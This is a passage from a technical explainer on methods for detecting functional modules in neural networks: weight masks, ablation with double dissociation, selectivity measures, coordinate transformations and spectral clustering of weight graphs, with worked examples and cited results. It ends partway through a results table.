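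Ramanujan and colleagues went further with a method that involves no random sampling. Each weight has a score, and the mask keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, up to a fixed percentage. A weight's score rises when its signal would push the next unit in the direction that reduces the loss. In a Wide ResNet-50, a convolutional network with more channels than the standard version, they found a subnetwork of random, untrained weights that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet despite being smaller.

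They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each has a tiny probability *q* of working well, and there are *S* of them, the probability that none works is roughly (1 − *q*)<sup>*S*</sup>. As a network gets wider, *S* grows so fast that this probability approaches zero.

Random networks can appear to specialise. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) describes a network with fixed random weights that performs thousands of tasks, each with its own mask. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) builds on such results to extract small subnetworks that each recognise a single class. A mask that performs well on its task, or overlaps little with another task's mask, is therefore weak evidence that training produced a module.

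Csordás and colleagues respond that they trained each mask on an already trained network, using part of that network's original training data. The mask's best solution should then be the one the network already has, and training may leave fewer other subnetworks that could do the task. They also ran two checks.

In the first check, they applied a mask to only the early layers or only the later ones. If the mask had built a new subnetwork, its early layers would probably send signals that the unmasked later layers couldn't use. In nearly all cases, including the simple convolutional network, accuracy fell only a little. The exception was a large fully connected network on the task with two sums, when they masked only the early layers. A smaller version of that network passed, so the researchers suspect that the large one combined several redundant pathways and that the mask cut some of them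 in half. The check is informative only if the mask removes a good share of the weights, because a mask that removes almost nothing will pass whether or not it has built a new subnetwork.

The second check tested whether training a mask twice gives the same result. The researchers trained ten simple convolutional networks without dropout, chose ten random pairs of classes for each, and trained two masks for every pair. The average IoU between the two masks was 93.3%. Random masks would overlap that much only if they kept about 96% of the weights, which is unlikely because the researchers used pairs of classes to make the masks small. The high overlap rules out sampling noise as the main influence on these masks, but masks trained on a random network might be just as repeatable. The check with half-masked networks is better evidence that the masks capture something the network already used.

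### Penalty strength and spare capacity

The results also depend on *α*. If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks appear to share more than they do. If it is too strong, the masks lose essential weights. To choose *α*, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full set of tasks and raise *α* until accuracy starts to drop, then lower it until accuracy is above, for example, 95% of the original. In the arithmetic experiments, the results weren't very sensitive to the exact value, and the same value worked for networks of different sizes.

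Networks that are too small for their tasks tend to share more weights. On addition and multiplication, the amount of sharing kept changing as the networks grew well beyond the size needed to solve the task.

A further experiment with fully connected networks shows how spare capacity affects weight sharing. The network learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. The researchers trained masks and weights together, froze the weights that each task used, and trained a new first layer for each task. That layer could have put the pixels back in order, which would have made all the later layers reusable. Yet tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while there was free space. Sharing increased only once a layer filled up, first in the output layer, which had the fewest weights.

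When old weights instead started with an 88% chance of being in the new mask and unused weights with a 27% chance, the tasks shared far more weights in later layers. The amount of sharing therefore depends partly on the mask's starting probabilities, and a small amount doesn't mean that the tasks couldn't share weights.

### Inside, touching and number

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran a more demanding test on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50. Each network had to pick which of four images broke a rule. In one version, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, while in the fourth the shape was outside, not touching, or both. Two other versions each combined one of these properties with the number of shapes.

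A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn the combination as a whole. To find out which it does, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each property and tested the masked networks on sets of images in which only "inside" was wrong and sets in which only "touching" was wrong. If "inside" has its own module, keeping only that module should give high accuracy on the first kind of set and low accuracy on the second, and removing it should do the reverse.

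They compute the masks without random sampling. Each weight has a number *s* and a mask value of σ(*βs*), where *β* grows to 200 during training. If *s* is 0.02, the mask value is 0.505 when *β* is 1 but 0.98 when *β* is 200, so the mask values gradually move close to 0 or 1. They also replaced batch normalisation with normalisation that computes averages separately for each image, because the full network's averages don't apply to a subnetwork.

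Lepori and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network, rule and property, with three trained networks for each, though one ResNet-50 failed to learn its rule. When they kept only the weights selected by a mask, accuracy was significantly higher on the intended property in all 12 combinations. When they removed those weights instead, the difference was significant in only five. In ResNet-50, removal clearly separated "inside" from number. With "touching" and number, it revealed a module for "touching" but not for number, which they think was spread more widely through the network.

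They then trained masks in the same way on ResNet-50s with random weights, and again found subnetworks that did well on one property and poorly on the other. This difference wasn't significantly larger for trained networks than for random ones in any of the six combinations. Removing the subnetworks did produce significantly different results for trained and random networks in three of the six, the same three in which removal had shown a module. So the test of keeping a subnetwork couldn't, alone, distinguish a network that had learned the rule from one that hadn't learned anything.

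This control is less useful for the removal test. Removing the subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 left accuracy at chance on both properties, but a random network's accuracy is presumably not much better than chance even before the removal. Removing the same number of random weights from the trained network would be more informative.

The choice of settings also favoured finding modules. For each network and property, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first layer to mask. Among those whose subnetwork reached 90% accuracy, they chose the one where removing the subnetwork separated the two properties most. They used different images for this choice than for the final test, so they weren't simply fitting chance patterns in the test images. But the results describe the clearest separation the search found, and they tested the random networks with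 settings chosen for the trained ones.

The size of the masks varied with these choices. In one ResNet-50, the mask for "touching" kept about 42% of the weights that could be masked. In another network trained on the same rule, masking started one stage earlier and the mask kept less than 4%.

For one ResNet-50 trained on "inside" and number, the researchers also measured mask overlap layer by layer, from the last convolutional stage onwards. They trained three masks for each property and divided the number of weights in all three by the number in at least one. In the convolutional layers, this ratio was at least 0.96 for "inside" but only 0.13 to 0.37 for number. Repeated training therefore does not always produce masks as similar as those Csordás and colleagues found.

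The masks for the two properties had an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.12 in those layers. The "inside" masks kept about 27% of the weights and the number masks about 15%. Random sets of those sizes would have an IoU of roughly 0.1, so the two properties shared about as many weights as expected by chance. The IoU was higher in the two fully connected layers that followed, at 0.24 and 0.32.

### Protecting what a network has learned

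If a mask identifies the weights a task needs, freezing them should preserve performance on that task while the network learns another. Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, tested this with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They trained a ResNet-18 on one style and learned a mask with the Gumbel method. Then they froze the weights in the mask, reset the others to their values from before any training on the first style, and trained those on a second style.

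Accuracy on the original style was 0.9 to 8.8 percentage points higher with the mask than without it, depending on the style, but accuracy on the new style was 1.9 to 8.6 points lower. Freezing the weights furthest from the average value, instead of those the mask selected, brought no clear benefit for the original style, so the trained mask contained information that the sizes of the weights didn't. The lower accuracy on the new style suggests that changing some of the frozen weights would have helped the network learn it. Khanna and colleagues masked and retrained only the final layer, so the experiment can't show whether the convolutional filters are separable.

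### Criticism of masks and an alternative

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) criticises mask-training methods for random networks, arguing that the straight-through estimator can bias and slow the search and that these methods often add settings that are hard to tune. Csordás and colleagues use the same estimator. It still introduces errors in a single step, but they argue that these don't build up from layer to layer, because the estimator acts directly on the weights and each gradient path contains at most one such approximation.

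*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) raises a more basic objection. A mask with values between 0 and 1 can only keep, weaken or remove individual weights. Using one assumes that individual weights are the right parts to divide the network into, but training may not organise a network that way. If two tasks depend on different combinations of the same weights, as with the sum and difference of two units in the earlier example, no mask of this kind can separate them. Two masks can therefore share most of their weights even when the functions are separate, just as they can share few weights even when the network is untrained.

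Despite these criticisms, researchers still train masks this way. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses the Gumbel-sigmoid on transformers that process speech, with one mask for weights and another for the connections between components. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) uses the straight-through estimator to look for task-specific subnetworks in a network that steers an underwater vehicle.

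The ablation scores that Shi and colleagues used on fully connected networks avoid the risk of building a new subnetwork, because they don't involve searching for a combination of weights that happens to work. If the selected weights can still perform their rule, the network probably already used them for it. The result depended on both the form and the strength of the penalty during training. A penalty on squared weights, which mostly just shrinks them, led to much larger sets of selected weights, with lower accuracy on the rule, than penalties that drive weights to zero. Unlike ablation scores, a trained mask tests many weights together, so it can find redundant ones.

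## Removing candidate modules and checking what fails

A ranking or a trained mask identifies a set of weights or channels that might form a module. To find out whether the network depends on that set, the researcher removes it and retests the network on every task. If the set is a functional module, the network should fail at one task and perform the others almost as well as before.

### The procedure

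Suppose a researcher suspects that four of the 16 channels in the digit network's second layer matter only for naming the digit, and four others only for naming the ink colour. The test has five steps:

1. Split the images into a selection part and a test part.
2. Choose both sets of channels on the selection part, for example by removing each channel on its own and recording how much worse each task gets.
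3. Remove the digit set and measure accuracy on both tasks with the test part. Put it back and do the same with the colour set.
4. Remove random sets of four channels from the same layer and measure both tasks again.
5. Repeat everything on networks trained from other seeds.

Using separate images to rank channels and to test their removal matters because some channels rank highly partly by luck. Removing those channels will look more harmful than it really is if the effect is measured on the same images used to rank them.

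Removing random sets shows how much damage comes from losing any quarter of the layer. There are only 1,820 ways to pick four channels out of 16, so the researcher can try them all. A layer with 512 channels has too many possible sets, so the researcher tests a few hundred random ones instead. Removing a selected set may do more damage than removing a random one because its channels are highly active and contribute a lot to every task. To check this, the researcher can draw the random sets from channels that are about as active as the selected ones.

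### What to put in a channel's place

The next layer needs a value from every channel, so removing a channel means overwriting its output with values that carry no information about the image. The simplest choice is zero, but setting the output to zero can disrupt the network beyond the loss of that channel's information.

Suppose a channel's output is always between 4.9 and 5.1, and a later unit with a bias of −5 adds this output to another signal that ranges from 0 to 2. Normally the 5 and the −5 cancel, and the unit passes on the other signal. Setting the channel to zero keeps the unit's total at or below −3, so ReLU turns it into 0 and the other signal is lost. Replacing the channel's output with its mean of 5 changes almost nothing. Only mean replacement shows that the network needs just a constant from this channel.

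Mean replacement is harder when the tasks use different images. If a channel averages 5 on digits and 1 on clothes, the overall mean of 3 is unusual for both. Using 5 for digits and 1 for clothes avoids that, but the channel still passes information about the type of image to the next layer. A mean can also be a value that never occurs, such as 5 in a channel that outputs only 0 or 10. Copying the channel's values from another, randomly chosen image solves this problem, but the researcher has to average the results over many such copies.

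It also matters where the replacement happens, because if a batch normalisation layer follows, it subtracts the channel's stored average and so turns a zero into another constant. To make the next layer receive zeros, the researcher has to overwrite the values after normalisation and ReLU.

### Double dissociation and difficulty

In this invented result, the two sets behave like modules:

| Channels removed | Digit accuracy | Colour accuracy |
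|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| Digit set | 41% | 96% |
| Colour set | 95% | 38% |
| Random sets, average | 88% | 90% |

Each set ruins its own task and does less harm to the other task than a random set does. This is a double dissociation. A second network might give these results:

| Channels removed | Digit accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% |
| Digit set | 41% | 96% |
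| Colour set | 62% | 90% |
| Random sets, average | 60% | 95% |

Removing the digit set has exactly the same effect as before, but removing the colour set also harms digits more than colours, and so does removing channels at random. Digits fail first because they are the harder task: naming ten digits takes most of the layer, while almost any handful of channels can tell six inks apart. A researcher who tested only the digit set would miss this and report a module for digits.

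The dissociation index of Saha and colleagues, *D*, summarises such a table as the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended one, or 0 if that is negative. In the first network, the intended losses are 0.57 and 0.61 and both unintended losses are 0.03, so *D* is 0.54. In the second, removing the colour set lowers accuracy by 0.09 on its own task and 0.36 on the other, so *D* is 0. The index can't reach 1 in practice, because accuracy rarely falls below chance. With ten digits and six colours, even a perfect separation would score only about 0.82 here, so values from tasks with different numbers of answers aren't directly comparable.

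One way to handle unequal difficulty is to make the easier task harder, say by using six similar shades of blue, until random removals hurt both tasks about equally. Another is to remove more and more channels and plot accuracy on both tasks. If removing digit channels always hurts digit accuracy more, and removing colour channels always hurts colour accuracy more, difficulty alone can't explain the results.

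Even a clear double dissociation may come from the heads, so this test also needs the earlier comparison with trained heads on a random trunk.

### Faces and objects in one network

Some areas of the human visual cortex respond more to faces than to anything else. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked whether such specialisation can arise without anyone designing it. They trained a VGG16, a convolutional network with 13 convolutional layers, to recognise both faces (1,714 people) and objects (423 categories).

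Dobs and colleagues used ablation rather than activity to identify the filters that served each task. They ranked the filters by how much removing them impaired each task, and in the last convolutional layer they labelled the top 20% for faces as face-specific and the top 20% for objects as object-specific. Removing the face-specific filters selectively impaired face recognition. They found similar divisions, to varying degrees, for other visual categories. They conclude that training for several tasks tends to produce specialisation even when nothing in the design favours it, and they conjecture that the same is true of brains.

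The unequal damage from removing these filters is stronger evidence for modules in an undivided convolutional trunk than an activity ranking could give, because it shows what the network can't do without them. The labels alone mean little, because every network has a top 20% of filters for each task, whether or not it has modules. A small overlap between these sets would also be expected by chance. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so each set contains about 102, and two random sets of that size would share only about 20.

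Two familiar confounds may also each account for some of the division. The faces and objects come from different collections of photographs, and the last convolutional layer is fairly close to the outputs, where each task has its own weights.

*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) argues that a network can acquire face processing from training on objects. If so, a network can process faces with filters it learned for objects. This is compatible with the finding that a network trained on both tasks divides its filters between them, because that division would be just one way to process faces.

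Miao (2025) removed filters from the same trained VGG16, then trained the network further on one of the tasks or on both at once. Unlike ablation alone, this tests whether other filters can learn to do what the removed ones did. If face recognition recovers after the face filters are removed, the trained network needed those particular filters, but others could have done the job. Training on both tasks makes the test harder because the remaining filters must still support object recognition while they learn to recognize faces.

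### Selective filters and necessary filters

Ablation is slow, so many researchers instead look for selective units, which respond more strongly to one kind of input than to others. They treat selectivity as a sign that the unit matters for that input. This assumption can be checked in the network trained on faces and objects, because its filters have already been ranked by ablation.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four common measures of face selectivity with that ranking. The simplest is the face selectivity index, which is the difference between a unit's responses to faces and to other images, divided by their sum. The others are *d*′, which scales that difference by how much the responses vary, and two statistical tests of whether the unit responds more to faces. The index classified up to 20% of the single units in a layer as face-selective, while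 the other measures classified at most 3%. When Lado and Dobs scored whole filters instead, *d*′ selected the most, up to 35% of them.

None of the measures agreed well with ablation. In the last convolutional layer, the face selectivity index came closest, with a rank correlation of −0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. The sign is probably negative only because rank 1 stands for the most important filter. A researcher who chose filters by selectivity would therefore remove many that face recognition hardly depends on and leave many that it needs.

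For each measure, Lado and Dobs also trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the outputs of the 96 filters that the measure chose. The classifiers all did about equally well. Each measure may find good face filters in a different way, or almost any 96 of the 512 filters may carry enough information about a face. Either way, identifying people from a set of filters doesn't show that the network relies on that set.

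### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it can't show whether a network would have needed such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective units became during training.

They used convolutional networks that classify photographs, and measured each channel's preference for a class with Madan and colleagues' selectivity formula, (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the average output for the preferred class and *b* that for the rest. They averaged this over the channels in each layer, then over the layers, and added the result to the loss:

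loss = classification error − *α* × mean selectivity.

Training minimises the loss, so a negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its units stands for one class. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

The first test used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With *α* at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy was no different from the ordinary network's. Accuracy fell progressively only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

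On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. A ResNet20 lost no accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG16 lost about one point after a tenfold reduction.

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. Even the smallest increase that Leavitt and Morcos tried significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at *α* = 5. At a setting where accuracy had already fallen, most channels still responded to at least 80% of the images, so the penalty had not simply silenced most channels for most images. Silencing them could also have raised the selectivity scores, because a channel that rarely responds can easily score as selective.

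A network can therefore learn to classify images with very little class selectivity in its channels. A selective channel in an ordinary network may still be useful, because that network may have come to depend on it even though it could have learned another solution. Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier experiment in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class that the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to mask these losses in the overall accuracy.

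Class selectivity also differs from specialisation in a task. Suppose a channel in a CIFAR-10 network outputs 1 for all six animal classes and 0 for all four vehicle classes. It separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its selectivity score is only 0.29 because its average output for the classes other than its "preferred" one is 5/9. A network with an average selectivity of 0.3 could be full of such channels, so a low average doesn't show that the network has no modules.

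The penalty acts on single channels, so a network could reduce it by spreading its selectivity over combinations of channels. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other linear changes to the activations. Low-selectivity networks resembled ordinary ones less closely than they resembled one another, so the penalty had not merely rotated the selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the weighted combinations of channels with the highest class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations of channels.

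The last two convolutional layers were an exception. Their maximum stayed almost the same however strong the penalty was, and Leavitt and Morcos suggest this is because they are close to the output layer. The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum, so the layers just before it have to contain combinations that separate the classes. In those layers, low selectivity in single channels is very weak evidence about whether the network separates its functions.

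### Modules in combinations of units

To find such combinations, Saha and colleagues transform a layer's activations into new coordinates and divide these into three blocks. One block should serve task A, another task B, and the remainder holds everything else. They allow three kinds of transformation, each more flexible than the last:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so every coordinate is still a single unit.
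- An orthogonal transformation rotates the axes but keeps them at right angles.
- An invertible transformation can also stretch and tilt the axes, as long as the original activations can be recovered.

A rotation can give the sum and difference of two units their own axes, as in the earlier example of left and right brightness, but directions that aren't perpendicular need more than a rotation. Suppose two units output *u* and *v*, task A depends on *u* alone, and task B depends on *u* + *v*. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each task its own axis. If *u* is 3 and *v* is 1, task A uses 3 and task B uses 4. Setting *u* to zero removes what task A needs, but it also reduces task B's input from 4 to 1.

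An invertible transformation can use *u* and *u* + *v* as the new coordinates, which are 3 and 4 when *u* = 3 and *v* = 1. The researcher sets the first to 0, keeps the second at 4 and transforms back, which gives *u* = 0 and *v* = 4. Task B still gets 4, so only task A fails. However, *v* has risen from 1 to 4, a value it may never take on real inputs. Removing task B's coordinate instead gives *u* = 3 and *v* = −3, and a unit with ReLU cannot output a negative value.

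In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained each transformation so that a weighted sum of the coordinates in block A predicted the right answers for task A, and likewise for block B and task B. They then ran the network on new trials while setting one block to zero at every time step. One pair of tasks had nothing in common. The network had to respond in the direction opposite to a signal in the first task and report the stronger of two signals in the second.

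In networks with tanh units, the dissociation index rose from 0.00 for single units to 0.47 for an invertible transformation. The best permutation the search found scored only 0.08. Networks with softplus units scored 0.59 with single units, 0.73 with an orthogonal transformation and 0.70 with an invertible one. An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the right direction. Random answers would therefore be right 20% of the time, and the intact networks were right more than 95% of the time, so an index of 0.73 is close to a complete separation.

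Saha and colleagues also trained ten recurrent networks on a task with only two possible answers. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and about colour, and a signal told them which one to judge. Permutations and rotations found practically no separation, whatever the size of the blocks. Invertible transformations gave these average accuracies:

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
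| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. This is lower than 0.47, but the highest possible value here is about 0.37 because guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy on motion fell almost to the level of guessing, while accuracy on colour barely changed. Removing the remaining candidates affected both tasks equally, so these networks appear to combine two modules with shared components.

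The same networks show again that looking only for information can be misleading. For both motion and colour, Saha and colleagues found the single direction in the activations that best predicted the strength of the evidence. These directions explained 77% and 76% of its variance, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The blocks that mattered for accuracy had around 15 dimensions.

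### Content and style in image networks

Saha and colleagues used the same three kinds of transformation on networks that process images, but tested the result differently. They redrew photographs in the styles of different paintings and trained a transformation so that one block would represent a picture's content and another its style. They tested it on 100 new photographs, each redrawn in 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

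For each image, the researchers used one block at a time to find the 99 most similar images. The style ratio is the share of these neighbours with the image's style when using the style block, divided by the share when using the content block. The content ratio is the same measure for content, with the blocks swapped. Both ratios are about 1 if the blocks don't separate style from content. The table gives the style ratio first and the content ratio second.

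| Network | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 1.1, 1.0 | 7.2, 2.6 | 16.1, 5.3 |
| VGG-13 (convolutional) | 1.9, 0.9 | 4.7, 1.4 | 13.7, 3.1 |
| ConvNeXt Base (convolutional) | 0.9, 1.7 | 7.4, 3.4 | 15.3, 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.3, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.2 |

In the two convolutional networks that separate content from style, rotating the axes helps a lot and tilting them helps further, just as in the transformer. Sorting single channels into two groups helps little. The ratios don't show how good the retrieval is, because a ratio of 16 could come from 80% against 5% or from 16% against 1%.

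ResNet-50 shows almost no separation with any transformation, and the other ResNets are similar. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a way that a linear transformation can't easily isolate. Content isn't isolated either. In ResNet-50, an image's closest match in the style block has the same content almost exactly as often as its closest match in the content block does.

Another test of Swin-Base used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The content block tended to match these pictures by shape and the style block by texture. The evidence for the style block is weaker, because both blocks were good at finding images with similar textures.

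All these tests rely on retrieval, not ablation, and the motion and colour directions show that a network may not use the information it contains. The blocks remain candidate modules until someone tests the effect of removing them from a VGG or a ConvNeXt.

### Can a flexible transformation create a separation?

An invertible transformation of a layer with a thousand channels has a million adjustable numbers. It can amplify faint differences until they determine which images count as similar, so it might produce two neat blocks from a representation that isn't organised that way. In some of the vision experiments, the transformation stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, although Saha and colleagues also found clear separations with much less stretching.

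They have a good answer for the recurrent networks. They tried the method on pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two signals with and without a delay between them. The transformation was just as flexible and was trained in the same way, but the index never exceeded 0.052. The headline figures of 0.70 and 0.47 are the best of all the settings they tried, but the comparison is fair because the figure for the pairs with shared computation also comes from their best setting.

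In the ten motion and colour networks, the trained transformations gave an average index of 0.26. Random transformations that stretched the activations by the same amounts gave 0.0009, and transformations retrained on shuffled answers gave 0.01. Because these tests remove the blocks from a running network, a separation that existed only in the new coordinates would probably fail them.

The controls for the image networks are weaker. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, the separation disappeared. But training on shuffled labels doesn't push a transformation to put content in one block and style in the other, so the separation would disappear however flexible the transformation was. They also tried to separate the exact content of an image from its category, using drawings of digits, and failed, as they expected. A block that identifies the exact drawing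 also identifies the digit, so no transformation could have succeeded. The two controls show that the procedure doesn't always find modules, but they don't rule out that it exaggerates a weak separation.

The failure with ResNets is more persuasive. ResNet-50's last layer before the output has 2,048 channels, twice as many as Swin-Base's, so the transformation had more freedom there, yet the search found almost nothing. Flexibility alone is evidently not enough. The search could still have gone badly on ResNets for a technical reason, since Saha and colleagues mention that the results are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

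An untrained VGG or ConvNeXt would be a useful addition to these controls. Random filters also pass on colour and texture, and an invertible transformation might separate these from the scene's layout even if the network was never trained. An ablation test would also need a comparison with random blocks of the same size and the same amount of stretching. Removing a block along tilted axes can push channels to values that ReLU never produces, and a convolutional network might fail at a task for that reason alone.

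## Searching for modules without naming a task first

The tests described so far start from tasks the researcher chose, so they can only find modules for those tasks. If a network keeps separate channels for indoor and outdoor scenes, comparing digits with clothes won't reveal it. Clustering first divides the network into groups, using only the trained weights or the channels' activity, and the researcher then tries to find out what each group does. Groups that come from the weights are structural modules, and a further test is needed to show that they are also functional.

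### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), which can have weights representing the strength of each connection. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) treated every channel of a convolutional network as a node. An edge connects two channels in adjacent layers, and its weight is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights between them. With three-by-three filters, each edge weight is the sum of nine absolute values. If a batch normalisation layer lies between the two layers, the researchers multiply the edge weight by that layer's scaling factor. The digit network's two layers become a graph of 24 nodes and 128 edges.

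The clustering analysis of convolutional networks leaves out the input, output and fully connected layers. The heads' weights therefore can't form clusters directly, but training with those heads may still have shaped the filters.

Because the graph uses absolute values, it also leaves out the signs of the weights, which affect what a network does. In the earlier example of six units, with weights of +1 within a chain and −1 between chains, every edge would have the same weight. Rescaling a filter and compensating in the next layer also changes the edges, and may change the clusters, without changing the network's outputs.

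Hod and colleagues also built graphs from activity. The weight of each edge is the squared Spearman correlation between two channels over a set of images, measured before ReLU. Edges can connect channels in any two layers. Because the correlation is squared, two channels that always rise together have the same edge weight as two where one rises whenever the other falls.

### Finding clusters with a normalised cut

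A good cluster has strong edges inside it and weak edges to the rest of the graph. One could look for the split that cuts the least edge weight, but that often just slices off a single weakly connected node. The normalised cut corrects for this by dividing by the size of each cluster:

Ncut = sum over clusters of (weight of edges leaving the cluster / total edge weight at its nodes).

An edge inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each end. The result is 0 if no edges run between clusters, and lower values mean better-separated clusters.

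In this invented graph, channels 1 and 2 belong to one layer and channels 3, 4 and 5 to the next:

| | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Separating channel 5 from the other channels cuts a weight of only 1, but the normalised cut is 1/1 + 1/21 = 1.05. Separating channels 1, 3 and 5 from channels 2 and 4 cuts a weight of 2, but the normalised cut is lower, at 2/12 + 2/10 = 0.37.

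There are only 15 ways to split five nodes into two clusters, so a computer can try them all. The digit network's 24 nodes can be split in more than eight million ways, and VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional channels. Spectral clustering finds a good split without trying every possibility. It gives each node a number so that, at every node, the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers is the same fraction of the node's own number. Giving all the nodes the same number satisfies this with a fraction of 1 but doesn't separate them, so the method uses the solution with the next-highest fraction.

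For the graph above, that fraction is 0.643, and channels 1 to 5 get the numbers 1.00, −1.20, 0.87, −1.18 and 1.56. For channel 1, the average of the neighbours is (4 × 0.87 − 1.18 + 1.56) / 6 = 0.64, as it should be. Splitting the channels by sign puts 1, 3 and 5 in one cluster and 2 and 4 in the other, which is the split with the lowest normalised cut. No split into two clusters can score below 1 − 0.643 = 0.357. In a larger graph, the equivalent bound shows how close the result is to the best possible.

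To get more than two clusters, the program computes several such solutions, so that each node has a list of numbers, and then groups nodes with similar lists. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for their smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They got similar results when they repeated some of the experiments on the smaller networks with 8 and 12 clusters.

### Comparing with shuffled weights

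A clustering program returns clusters even when the network has no meaningful ones. The six edge weights in the small graph can be arranged in 60 different ways, and in 24 of them the best split has a normalised cut of 0.37, the same as in the original graph. Shuffling the weights at random would therefore produce clusters this clean 40% of the time. A low normalised cut is evidence of structure only if it is lower than almost all the values from shuffled copies of the same network.

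In a convolutional network, the result also depends on what the researcher shuffles. Suppose half of a layer's three-by-three blocks contain nine weights of 1 and the other half contain nine zeros, so every edge is either 9 or 0. Shuffling whole blocks is the stricter control because it keeps these strong and weak edges. Shuffling individual weights puts about four or five ones in every block, which makes the edges nearly equal and leaves little to cluster. The trained network could cluster better than these shuffled copies just because weights in the same block tend to have similar sizes.

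In earlier work, with Daniel Filan as first author, the same group applied spectral clustering to trained networks. They found that trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. For some networks, then, the sizes of the weights could account for the clusters. In an early version of this work, later replaced, the group described networks as much more modular when trained with dropout.

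Clusters can also form when the task has no parts. The group trained fully connected networks on images of pure noise with random labels, which contain no sub-tasks for a network to separate. Networks that memorised the labels were as clusterable as networks trained on handwritten digits, while those that failed weren't particularly clusterable. Something about fitting the data must therefore produce clusters.

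An informal forum report goes further, saying that the group found no modularity beyond chance when it repeated its experiments with a different measure. The group's published conclusions are more positive. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a later workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues, still describes image classifiers, including ones trained on ImageNet, as often highly clusterable. Both accounts could be accurate if the forum report refers to particular networks or to an unpublished comparison. The forum report shouldn't count as a retraction of the published result.

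### Whether the clusters do anything

Hod and colleagues wanted to find out whether clusters have functions without inspecting each one by hand. They tested two properties. A cluster is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its channels respond to related things. Because layers at different depths represent different things, the researchers divided each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of channels from the same layer.

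To combine the comparisons, they rank each cluster among its 19 random sets. A cluster that comes first out of the 20 gets a value of 0.025, the next 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log(value) over all clusters in the network. It is about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random sets, and 3.69 if every cluster comes first.

The logarithm gives clusters near the top much more weight than clusters near the bottom. If half of the clusters rank first and half rank last, the statistic is 1.86, far above 0.98, even though the average rank is what chance would produce. A high value therefore means that unusually many clusters stand out, but the typical cluster may still be no more important than a random set.

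The researchers therefore also report an effect measure,

2*x* / (*x* + *μ*),

where *x* is the accuracy lost without the cluster and *μ* is the average loss for the random sets. They average this over all clusters. A value of 1 means no difference for a single cluster, but the average can mislead. If half the clusters cause no loss and the other half cause twice the random loss, the clusters are exactly as harmful on average as random sets, yet the measure comes out at 0.67.

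They formed clusters from either weights or activity, and did so either over the whole network or layer by layer. Their small convolutional network, with three layers of 64 channels, classified handwritten digits. A larger VGG-style network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the rest were standard networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the range over the four ways of clustering. Its class and image columns show coherence.

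| Network | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class, Fisher | Image, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 1.10 to 1.73 | 0.81 to 1.08 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 1.02 to 1.10 |
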